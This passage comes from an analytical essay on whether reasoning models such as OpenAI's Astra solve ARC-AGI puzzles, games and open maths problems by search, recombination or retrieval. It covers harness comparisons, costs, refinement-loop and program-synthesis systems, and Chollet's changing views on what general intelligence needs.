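| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The top row shows that with reasoning set to "none", Astra still solved almost everything in the Provider Adapter harness, and in the Standard harness it scored twice what it did at the low setting. These results count against the view that Astra wins by searching through a long chain of thought.

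Astra may still have reasoned in its replies at "none", though. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, its standard prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. That could explain why "none" beat "low", since the harness keeps reasoning written in the reply but discards private reasoning. The costs are consistent with this explanation. In the Standard harness, the tests cost $49,791 at "none" and $26,098 at maximum effort, so Astra was not using less computation at "none". But taking more moves at "none" would also have raised the cost.

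The 61-point difference between the harnesses at "none" is also hard to explain. If Astra produced no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, and the gain must have come from compaction or something else that OpenAI's software keeps. Alternatively, the setting may not switch off all the hidden reasoning. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not let them see what the adapter preserves.

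If the replies are short as well, Astra must either work out most of its play in its activations or have learned it in training. Amortized search would then be a good description. Counting the visible tokens per move at each setting would help settle this.

### Composed on the spot or learned in training

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. It paid its human players for each game they completed, not for using fewer actions, so the comparison may slightly overstate Astra's advantage. Still, Astra used too few actions to have won by trying everything. If it searched, it must have done so in its own reasoning or activations, using what it had seen so far.

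A player can need few actions because it quickly composes a good theory of a new game, or because it has practised on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize tried to rule out the second explanation by keeping most of the games private, giving them different mechanics from the public ones, and rejecting games that resembled each other. It counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. For example, if each game needs 100 lines on its own, a joint solution of 100 lines or fewer suggests that the second game adds nothing new.

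That test compares ARC Prize's games with each other, not with any training material a company may have generated. In the paper that introduced the games, ARC Prize describes how a company could prepare for a benchmark. A model invents puzzles in the benchmark's style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most tests would resemble something the model had practised. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. OpenAI's published account of Astra doesn't rule out the same thing having happened with the games.

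Scores from other models don't settle the question. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 94.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% of ARC-AGI-2, scored 3.26% on the games. A model can be good at inferring rules from grids without playing the games well. The leading models may have acquired a general ability to explore and remember, or their developers may have trained them on games. Some of the difference could also come from the harness, and the table doesn't show which one was used for each score.

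Astra's replays could provide better evidence. For at least some games, ARC Prize has estimated the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows the rules, and has recorded the fewest that any person used on a first attempt. The difference is roughly the number of actions it takes to learn how the game works. A player that works out its theory from observation has to take these extra actions. If Astra often finished close to the lower figure, or acted on a rule before any grid had revealed it, the rule probably came from training. Astra used half as many actions on average as the median person, but this doesn't show that it knew the rules from training, because ordinary players waste moves.

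Changing the games would be a more decisive test. Designers could take a game that Astra plays well and change one rule in a way that is rare in games, such as making a key work differently after every third use. If Astra composes its theories, it should need a few more actions to discover the change and then recover. If it relies on patterns from similar games, it should keep applying the usual rule, as Opus did in ka59. Researchers could also train a small model on games with known rules and hold out certain combinations of rules for testing, as Yuan and colleagues did with functions on strings.

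### An 80-year-old problem about distances

Mathematicians can be more confident that a proof is new because they know the literature. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 such pairs, and a large square grid of n points has about 2n.

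Erdős found a way to do better. In a large grid, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows diagonal steps as well as straight ones. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into distances of 1. By choosing the scale carefully, he obtained about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, for some constant C. As n grows, log log n also grows, so the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

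Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that allow many more differences of length one. It used two tools from algebraic number theory, infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools could answer a question about points in a plane.

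Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that it depends crucially on ideas traceable, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians. Building a proof from such ideas is recombination in Chollet's sense. The model could not have retrieved the complete proof, because nobody had written one.

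The model could still have retrieved a general strategy, such as replacing a simple number system with a richer one. But it also had to combine ideas from distant fields and get every step of a long argument right. If "approximate retrieval" includes this, then describing a model's reasoning that way no longer implies much about what the model can't do.

OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no outside software for exploring proof strategies, so any search for the idea took place in the model's own reasoning. OpenAI later measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computation. A success rate that rises with computation would be consistent with search, but repeated guessing would produce the same rise.

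### Astra's ten proofs and the unknown number of failures

In August 2026, a month before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions by an internal version of the model to ten problems that, according to Quartz (2026), had been open for at least ten years. One was to find the largest volume a convex shape can have, in any number of dimensions, if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Another was whether non-sofic groups exist, a central question about which infinite groups can be approximated by finite ones.

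Astra also translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The files contain no gaps marked for later completion. A human reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Errors are more likely to go unnoticed in informal proofs. In February, OpenAI submitted solutions to ten research problems from a project called First Proof. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that the company initially believed its answer to the second problem was probably correct, then changed its mind after experts discussed it.

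Astra wrote the Lean versions after it had found the arguments, so it does not seem to have used the formal checker to choose among candidates on these problems. It had to judge its own ideas as it went along, although a checker may have taught it to do so during training. The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's price, or $200 a problem. The o3 preview cost $4,560 per ARC puzzle at its higher setting. The comparison is rough because prices per token have changed, but it doesn't suggest blind sampling on a huge scale.

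The $2,000 figure probably leaves out failed attempts. In Marcus's *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis asks how many problems OpenAI tried. Solving ten out of ten would mean something very different from solving ten out of several thousand. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each.

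Failures matter as much as successes in the dispute about mechanism. If Astra mainly adapts known arguments, it should fail more often on problems whose solutions need tools that don't yet exist, and a list of successes can't show whether it does. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced a better test, with a fixed budget for each system and 68 open problems that Erdős posed or inspired, all stated in Lean. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several systems on ten problems from mathematicians' current research and published referees' reports on the answers.

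Mowshowitz adds that Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, both older than Astra, have since proved that non-sofic groups exist. The older models evidently could find a proof once someone asked the right question. But by then the people asking knew that such groups exist and that a proof could be found, so they knew where to direct the models and when to persist.

### What the narrations leave out

OpenAI released an abridged version of the chain of thought for the unit distance proof. For the ten later results, it released what it calls a model's narration of its thinking process. Readers can follow the main ideas in these texts and see how one might have led to another. An abandoned approach in a narration is some evidence that the model considered alternatives.

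However, a narration can't show how many approaches the model tried or whether each failure influenced the next attempt. If the model tried 300 unrelated ideas before finding a good one, a summary could present the three most sensible failures and then the solution, which would look like an orderly search. A model that thought of the right approach immediately could also narrate plausible reasons for choosing it. Mathematicians' papers have the same limitation, because they usually leave out most of what went wrong.

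A correct proof also doesn't show that the written reasoning produced it. Valmeekam and colleagues trained maze models on irrelevant intermediate steps, and those models also found correct paths. Their mazes were much simpler than an open geometry problem, and it is hard to imagine a model solving one of those without using its intermediate results, but the narrations don't let anyone test this.

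With the original chain of thought and access to the model, researchers could apply the method that Bogdan and colleagues used on ordinary problems. They would restart the model many times just before and just after the sentence that first mentions richer number systems. If the success rate jumped from, say, 1% to 40%, that sentence would contain the decisive choice. The text before it would show whether the model reached the idea by eliminating alternatives or simply thought of it.

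### Fields where a computer can check the answer

Marcus doubts that success in mathematics is strong evidence of success in other subjects. Software can verify mathematical answers, and a company can generate unlimited practice problems whose answers it knows. Neither is possible for military strategy or most other open-ended problems in the real world.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a checker, so models should improve fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check automatically. ARC Prize largely agrees. It argues that reasoning models work well where the base model knows the field and answers can be checked exactly, and adds that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in the same way.

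The unit distance proof is still new despite this objection. Practice on a million solved problems can teach a model which moves tend to work, but it can't supply a proof that nobody had found. A checker for finished proofs is also little help halfway through an open problem, when the model has to decide whether to pursue an unproved idea for another thousand tokens.

Marcus's argument does apply to ARC-AGI-3, even though its games contain no mathematics. Their rules are fixed and a computer detects a win, so a company could generate and score practice games as easily as equations.

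## The same puzzles solved with code, with words and with neither

Some systems clearly search over programs, because anyone can read and rerun the programs they write. Several have attempted the same puzzles as reasoning models. Chollet compared the two in ARC Prize's December 2024 article on o3. He thought o3 was doing the kind of program search he had long recommended, but with two important differences.

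Chollet guessed that o3 had two limitations. The first was that it wrote its programs in ordinary language. A computer can't run such a program on a puzzle's demonstrations, so another model has to evaluate it, and that evaluation may be wrong when the puzzle is unlike anything in the model's training data. The second was that o3 could not learn to write and evaluate programs on its own, as AlphaZero learned board games, and needed chains of thought from human experts. Later systems show whether search in ordinary language has to have these limitations.

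### Thousands of Python programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried program search with GPT-4o in June 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. For each puzzle, GPT-4o looked at the demonstrations and wrote several thousand Python programs that might turn each input grid into its output. The system ran them all, and GPT-4o revised the most promising failures after seeing how their grids differed from the correct ones, which brought the total to about 8,000 per puzzle. The system then took the programs that reproduced every demonstration, ran them on the test grid, and held a vote among their answers.

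Greenblatt's method solved about half of the public puzzles he tried, whereas GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC when it answered directly. Public puzzles seem to be easier than semi-private ones, since ARC Prize reports that the o3 preview scored 82.8% on public puzzles and 75.7% on semi-private ones. But that difference can explain only a small part of Greenblatt's improvement.

Checking the programs was the deciding factor. If one program in 2,000 is correct, about four of the 8,000 will be, usually too few to win a majority vote. Running the programs on the demonstrations still finds the correct ones, as long as few wrong programs also pass.

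Chollet had counted GPT-4o among the models that couldn't recombine what they knew. Evidently it occasionally could, and the computer's checks made those rare successes usable. If training made the same successes common, the model would seem to have gained a new ability.

### English instructions in place of Python

Jeremy Berman used a similar method, in which a language model improved Python programs over several generations. In 2025 he replaced Python with English. He found that many rules in ARC-AGI-2 are easy to state in a sentence or two but need long, fragile code.

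Chollet and colleagues divide Berman's method into an exploration phase and a verification phase, which alternate until the instructions work on every demonstration. In the first phase, a model writes many sets of instructions. In the second, a model applies each set to the demonstration inputs, and software compares the resulting grids with the correct ones. The model then receives the best instructions, along with the mistakes they produced, and writes improved versions. Using xAI's reasoning model Grok 4, the system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $30.40 per puzzle.

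Chollet's first difference is therefore only partly right. A language model has to carry out English instructions, and it may make mistakes. But the system doesn't need a model to judge the result, because the puzzle includes the correct outputs and software can compare two grids exactly.

English makes the test less informative than Python would. A Python program specifies how to produce its output, but an instruction like "complete the pattern" leaves the model to work out what the pattern is. Such an instruction could pass every demonstration even if the model would have produced the same grids without it. An experimenter could check this by giving the model no instructions and counting how many grids it still got right.

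### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues use the term "refinement loop" for methods like Berman's, which repeatedly turn a program into a slightly better one using feedback about what is wrong with it. The program can be Python code, English instructions, a chain of thought that a second model checks, or the weights of a neural network. In test-time training, for example, the system briefly trains a network on the demonstrations of the puzzle it is about to solve. The team that won the 2025 ARC competition used this method and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle.

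Another competitor, E. Pang, kept Python but had his system build a library of useful functions as it solved puzzles. A function that helped with one puzzle could then become a single step in a program for the next, which makes later programs shorter and much easier to find. With 20 operations, there are 3.2 million possible five-step programs. If one new function replaces four of those steps, the system needs only a two-step program, and 21 operations give just 441 of those.

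Software can also put a refinement loop around a reasoning model. The company Poetiq did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The improvement suggests that Gemini's chain of thought was not already a thorough search with reliable checks, although some of the gain could have come from extra attempts. Giving Gemini the same budget for independent attempts, with a vote to choose the answer, would show how much the feedback contributed.

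Chollet and colleagues think reasoning models also run refinement loops inside their chains of thought. They quote a chain in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution fails one of the puzzle's requirements and that it will try other arrangements. This looks like a refinement loop, but Claude judges for itself whether a requirement has failed, while Berman's software compares grids with known answers. Claude can therefore make mistakes when checking a solution that Berman's software can't.

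### Learning without human-labelled reasoning

Chollet's second difference soon disappeared. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to write long chains of thought from rewards for correct answers, without human-labelled examples. SOAR, a program-synthesis system, learns in a similar way. It uses a language model to write and refine programs for ARC puzzles, then trains the model on the record of those searches. It needs no human-written solutions or special language for grids. Chollet and colleagues awarded the SOAR paper second prize in 2025, and they credit the system with a large improvement among open-source solutions to ARC-AGI-1.

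SOAR is amortized search that outsiders can inspect. On puzzles it has learned to solve, the model retrieves more and searches less, which leaves it more time to search for solutions to harder ones.

Both systems started with a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including explanations and computer code, whereas AlphaZero learned from scratch. The second difference therefore holds only in a weaker form. These systems still need a great deal of reasoning written by humans, although they don't need humans to label the reasoning they produce.

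### Finding the rule or predicting the grid

A system can also solve a grid puzzle without producing a rule. Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They trained two networks with the same architecture on the same puzzles, one to write a Python program from the demonstrations and the other to predict the test output directly. They generated the puzzles by varying Python solutions to ARC's training set.

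The networks nevertheless solved different puzzles. The one that wrote programs was better at exact calculation and at combining several ideas, while the one that predicted grids was better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression. For instance, counting the cells in each shape and keeping the second-largest shape would suit a program, and tidying up a smudged drawing would suit direct prediction. The two networks worked better together than either did alone.

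Their result suggests a way to study reasoning models. If a chain of thought works like a program, it should help most on puzzles where written programs do better, such as those with counting or several steps. If it mainly prompts the model's memory, there is less reason to expect that pattern. Finding the pattern would not be conclusive, because a model might recall counting procedures especially well, but researchers would learn more from it than from an overall score.

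### Solvers that write neither code nor words

Small neural networks have solved many ARC puzzles without writing anything except the answer. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has only seven million parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM starts with a rough answer y to the puzzle x and a set of internal numbers z. It first updates the numbers several times, using the puzzle and its current answer, and then uses the numbers to update the answer:

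z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times, then y ← f(y, z).

It runs this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct a mistake in an earlier draft. This is a refinement loop, but it contains no sentence or line of code that a person could read as a rule.

CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and has no training before it sees the puzzle. It looks for a short description of the puzzle, because a short description must capture some regularity. Suppose the demonstrations contain 300 output cells. One description lists all 300. Another describes a small network that predicts most of them, then lists the cells it gets wrong, and this is shorter if the network has found a real pattern. CompressARC adjusts the network's weights step by step to shorten this second description, without trying out separate candidates. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and solves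 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles.

Purely symbolic search did about as well in 2020. The winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations by brute force, with no neural network.

| System | What it changes as it looks for a solution | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition | Combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
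| CompressARC | The weights of a small network | 20% |
| TRM | A draft of the answer and some internal numbers | 45% |
| Greenblatt's system | Python programs | About 50% |
| o3 preview, six samples | Chains of thought | 75.7% |
| Berman's system | English instructions | 79.6% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the first two systems have almost nothing in common and reached about the same score. TRM's 45% is also close to the 41% that the released version of o3 scored at its low setting, although TRM can't produce text. We therefore can't tell from a score how a system found its answers. This weakens Chollet's original argument for program search in o3, which relied heavily on o3's jump in score.

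Chollet and colleagues also count a network's weights as a program. On that definition, all six systems would be searching for programs, but so would the training of any neural network. The claim that chains of thought are program search would then be true, but it would no longer distinguish reasoning models from the language models that Chollet had criticised.

### Programs that predict a game

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver also has to decide what to try next, because it gets no demonstrations except the ones its own actions produce. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that turns this into explicit program search. The language model writes a program P that predicts what will happen in the game:

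(ô, z′) = P(z, o, a).

Here o is the grid the player sees, a is an action, and z is anything the program needs to store, such as how much fuel is left. The program returns ô, its prediction of the next grid, and z′, the updated value of z.

The harness first replays every action so far through the program and reports each prediction that doesn't match what happened. The model uses those mismatches to revise its program. The model then chooses a goal and a search method, and the computer uses the program to search for a series of actions that reaches the goal, without making any real moves. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and abandons it as soon as a prediction fails. For example, the program may predict that a key will stay orange when the player crosses a certain square. If the key turns blue, the harness stops and the model has to add a rule about colour.

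Zeng and colleagues report that Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, winning every game with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard programming software, which also lets it run code and keep notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 62.3% to 96.7% at its maximum reasoning effort.

The researchers then removed parts of the harness and tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

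| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past actions through the program | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| With a description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

In one level, the player has to move and rotate pieces until their connectors meet, while one of the pieces grows. The model with the prose description kept going back over how the connectors worked and needed 1,219 actions. With a program, it could list the possible arrangements and needed 279.

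Yet the prose version did better than the version that had a program but didn't stop when a prediction failed, so writing a theory as code evidently helps little if the player ignores evidence against it. In one level, the version with the program assumed that refuelling stations worked more than once. It carried on for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

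The researchers reported these results themselves and tested only public games, so the models may have seen material about them in training. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *PRO-LONG* that the logs Schema's team released for Claude contain the better of up to two attempts at each game. Neither problem is likely to explain all of Fable 5's 40-point gain, because both harnesses used the same model, but the score on new games could be much lower.

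### Whether the program has to be code

A second experiment casts doubt on the value of code by itself. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of an agent on all 25 public games. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth also had tools that replayed past actions and reported every cell the program got wrong.

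| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With a program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings. With GPT-5.5 it lowered the score, perhaps because the model spent effort on a simulator that it could have spent on playing. The version with replay checks scored highest every time, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the description-only version. Changing to the newer model or raising the reasoning effort often affected the score more than changing the version did.

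With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that kept only a description completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 96.0%, and the version with replay checks scored 98.8%.

All four versions could run Python, so comparing them does not test words against code. An agent that only had to keep a description could still write a short script, use it once and throw it away. Rodionov also ran each version only once per game, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. In both experiments, programs helped most reliably when the system compared their predictions with what had actually happened.

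### A complete record and the means to search it

PRO-LONG gives the model much less guidance than Schema does. Its only addition to an ordinary coding agent is a file that records every action and grid. The prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to build a simulator. On the public games, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the file and 24.0% without it.

Fox and colleagues then took tools away. When GPT-5.5 could only read the file, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%, the score with the full set of tools. The agent without the file had Python too. The model therefore gained a lot only when it had both a complete record of what had happened and the ability to examine it with code.

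Code by itself also seems not to be enough. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an agent named OpenClaw, which had a memory and could run code, scored only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026.

Some models given PRO-LONG's file developed much of Schema's method on their own. Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the recorded actions through its own simulator and compared the results with the recorded grids. In a game with two blocks that move together through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote rules for how the blocks moved and ran a search over their possible joint positions. It found routes more than 50 actions long and scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the file.

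ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way around. It added programs for combat and for the patrols as it met them, then one that checked its predictions against the game. For longer games, it wrote small libraries. ARC Prize notes that these results measure the model and its tools together, and that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

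### From code to prose

Astra's maze programs leave little doubt that a language model can take part in program search. Astra proposed rules, wrote them in a precise language, tested them and extended them when the game introduced something new. Fable 5's replay script shows a model setting up its own evaluator without being told to. Readers can follow all this in the files, but they cannot see the models' private chains of thought.

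The retrieval account can still explain part of this. Searching a maze by listing every position one move away, then two moves away, and so on is a textbook method that the models have surely seen in code many times. They are less likely to have memorized the rules of the particular game, although nobody can rule that out for public games. As with the grid puzzles, a model could retrieve the search method and use it to find something new.

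The files don't show that the model does the same things when it only writes prose, since a model could be excellent at writing programs but poor at carrying out their steps itself. In PRO-LONG, the computer runs the simulator, compares the grids and keeps track of its place while trying thousands of positions. A model that works in prose has to do all three itself, and models were unreliable at these tasks in earlier experiments. They made mistakes in long procedures, misjudged their own attempts and went back to possibilities they had already rejected.

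Poor results in prose are also weak evidence that a model lacks the right theory. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in the standard harness, without running code, and 99.9% with a system that had it build and revise programs. Opus 5 may have understood many of those games well enough to write a correct program but not to simulate it in words. However, in 22 games its certified win came after uncertified sessions in the same run, during which it may have learned the game. Changes unrelated to code can also produce large gains, as OpenAI found when it preserved Sol's private reasoning between moves.

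Astra's results make it harder to argue that code is essential. It scored 100% on the public games in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize lists preserved reasoning and summaries of long histories as features of that harness, but not a code interpreter. Astra may have simulated the games in its activations or in its private chain of thought, using shorthand like that in its notes. It may also have known many of the games from training.

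Comparing Astra's mistakes with and without code could show whether it plays the same way in both cases. Researchers could take an early program of Astra's that contains a wrong rule, such as refuelling stations that never run out, and find positions where that rule predicts the wrong outcome. They could then have Astra play to the same point without code and ask what it expects to happen next. If its wrong expectations usually matched the program's wrong predictions, the prose and the code would probably express the same theory. If they varied between positions without following a consistent rule, Astra would be able to write the program but would not be using it when playing in prose.

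## What each reading implies for the missing ingredient of general intelligence

Chollet's conjecture about o3 mattered because of what he thought language models had lacked. He believed that general intelligence requires recombination, so if reasoning models can now recombine what they know, a major obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has gone. The argument goes like this:

- General intelligence requires the ability to recombine known operations at the time of use.
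- Earlier language models did not have this ability.
- Reasoning models have it.
- Therefore the missing ingredient has arrived.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't follow that reasoning models are generally intelligent. That would also require recombination to have been the only missing ingredient, which Chollet has never claimed.

### How well the argument holds up

Whether general intelligence requires recombination depends on how general intelligence is defined. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes two older ideas that Chollet contrasted in 2025. He associates one with Marvin Minsky, who thought of AI as machines doing tasks that people do, and the other with John McCarthy, who thought of it as solving problems without preparation. Recombination is necessary almost by definition under McCarthy's idea, because an unprepared solver can only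 use what it already knows in new arrangements. Under Minsky's idea, practice on enough tasks might suffice. No company could train a model on every possible task, but it might only need to cover the valuable ones.

Greenblatt's experiment showed that GPT-4o sometimes combined operations correctly, so earlier models had some ability to recombine them, though they rarely succeeded. Later models do it routinely. This distinction matters for forecasting because more training can make a rare success common, while an absent ability may require a new idea.

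Chollet at first relied on ARC-AGI-1 to support the claim that reasoning models can recombine. In January 2025 he wrote that a system that passes it has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and is doing more than using memorised skills, but that a pass shows "rather little about how intelligent your system is" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025).

A later result makes passing ARC-AGI-1 look even less impressive. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data, including altered copies of the training puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The o3 preview did somewhat better on the public puzzles, at 82.8%, but it could also write essays and software, while Cognizant's network can only fill in grids. Passing therefore doesn't imply general ability,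 either because a small, specialized network can also have some fluid intelligence or because a system can pass without any.

The better evidence for recombination comes from the models that Yuan and colleagues trained on invented functions and from the proof about unit distances. These results support the narrower claim that reasoning models can recombine operations in fields that their training covered well. ARC Prize (2025) noted the same limit in its annual review.

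A system can be good at recombining concepts and still lack other abilities. Chollet designed ARC-AGI-2 to test whether a system can combine concepts in new ways. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, did well on it but very poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### What Chollet has thought was missing

Chollet's opinion of language models was at its lowest before o3. He said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because money was going into language models at the expense of other methods (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

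In 2025 François Chollet thought that one ingredient had arrived, which he called test-time adaptation. This means that a system changes its own state to suit the task, and he counted writing chains of thought as one form of it. According to The Decoder, he still saw several things missing. Neural networks, in his view, were good at intuition based on resemblance but poor at exact rules, such as those for sorting a list. He wanted to combine them with a symbolic search that assembles programs from a library of reusable parts, and to have the system add to the library as it solved problems. At the time, o3 scored 1–2% on ARC-AGI-2.

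By November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. None of the three companies has said it added a symbolic search component like the one Chollet described. Training on ARC-like puzzles probably contributed, and a model might do a similar search in its chain of thought. But if Chollet was right about what the benchmark required, the companies either produced it through ordinary training or found another way to get the score.

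Chollet and Knoop later focused on other gaps. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" and that researchers should measure how well systems infer rules, explore and acquire skills. In ARC Prize's review of 2025, Knoop called for new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. He also wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still science fiction.

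According to Summify's machine-made summary, *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, Chollet said in a March 2026 interview that coding agents had improved because software tests give them a clear reward, not necessarily because they had more fluid intelligence. He expected AGI around 2030 and thought its core might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. His company, Ndea, is trying to replace neural networks with the shortest symbolic programs that explain the data. He put its chance of success at about 10–15%, so he evidently did not think AGI by 2030 depended on Ndea.

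Semafor reported in April that Chollet would regard rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 as real progress towards AGI. The gains came in September, with Astra. In a reaction that a reader copied to Hacker News, Chollet said he had expected a leading model to master the games about a year after their release. It took six months, so progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He also thought the new models would challenge opinions that people had formed by using older ones. In the copied passage, he doesn't say whether anything is still missing for general intelligence.

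### What each reading predicts

Developers should expect different things from a reasoning model depending on whether it answers a question by searching for programs, composing them directly, or retrieving stored patterns. The table shows what to expect if a model does only one of these.

| | Search at the time of use | New program, little search | Stored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | The model solves longer problems, but each extra step multiplies the cost | It helps until the model has room to carry out its program | It helps mainly by allowing more attempts, and then levels off |
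| Fields where answers are hard to check | Results are poor unless the model can judge its own candidates | Results are good where the model knows the operations, but mistakes go unnoticed | Results are good only close to the training data |
| Examples needed for a new task | Few | Few | Many, unless training included something similar |
| New ideas needed | Better judgement and guidance | Ways to learn new operations | A way to get beyond the training data, or much wider training |

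The returns to computation follow from simple arithmetic. If a search has b plausible options at each step, a program of d steps has bᵈ candidates, so a budget of C candidates is enough for

d = log C / log b

steps. With three options per step, ten times the computation allows about two more steps. With 20 options it allows less than one. A developer who believes in search should therefore work on guidance, since narrowing the options from 20 to three lets the same budget reach programs 2.7 times as long. A model that knows which program to write needs tokens only to carry it out, so ten times the tokens would cover a program ten times as long if it made no mistakes. A model that retrieves patterns gains from extra attempts on problems where one of its patterns sometimes works, and gains nothing on the others.

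Astra's results don't settle which of these is right. With OpenAI's harness, it did almost as well without reasoning as with a lot of it, which looks more like composition or retrieval than search. But a score that starts at 96.7% can't rise much. With the Standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort, which could come from longer searches or from better notes.

People who disagree about the mechanism make nearly the same prediction, that models will do worse in fields where answers are hard to check. ARC Prize, Kambhampati and Marcus all associate the models' best results with answers that a computer can verify. On the retrieval account, this is because the checker determines which patterns the model stores. On the search account, it is because the model needs something like a checker to recognise a good candidate. Poor results outside mathematics and code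 would therefore not distinguish the two accounts.

Astra's results in tests by the company Artificial Analysis don't divide so neatly between fields. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra matched the overall score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse on customer support, reasoning over long documents and scientific programming, even though a computer can check most scientific programs. TNW adds that Astra improved at long office and research tasks, which are much harder to mark automatically. Whether a field has exact answers is evidently not the only thing that determines where a new model improves.

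### How much experience a model needs

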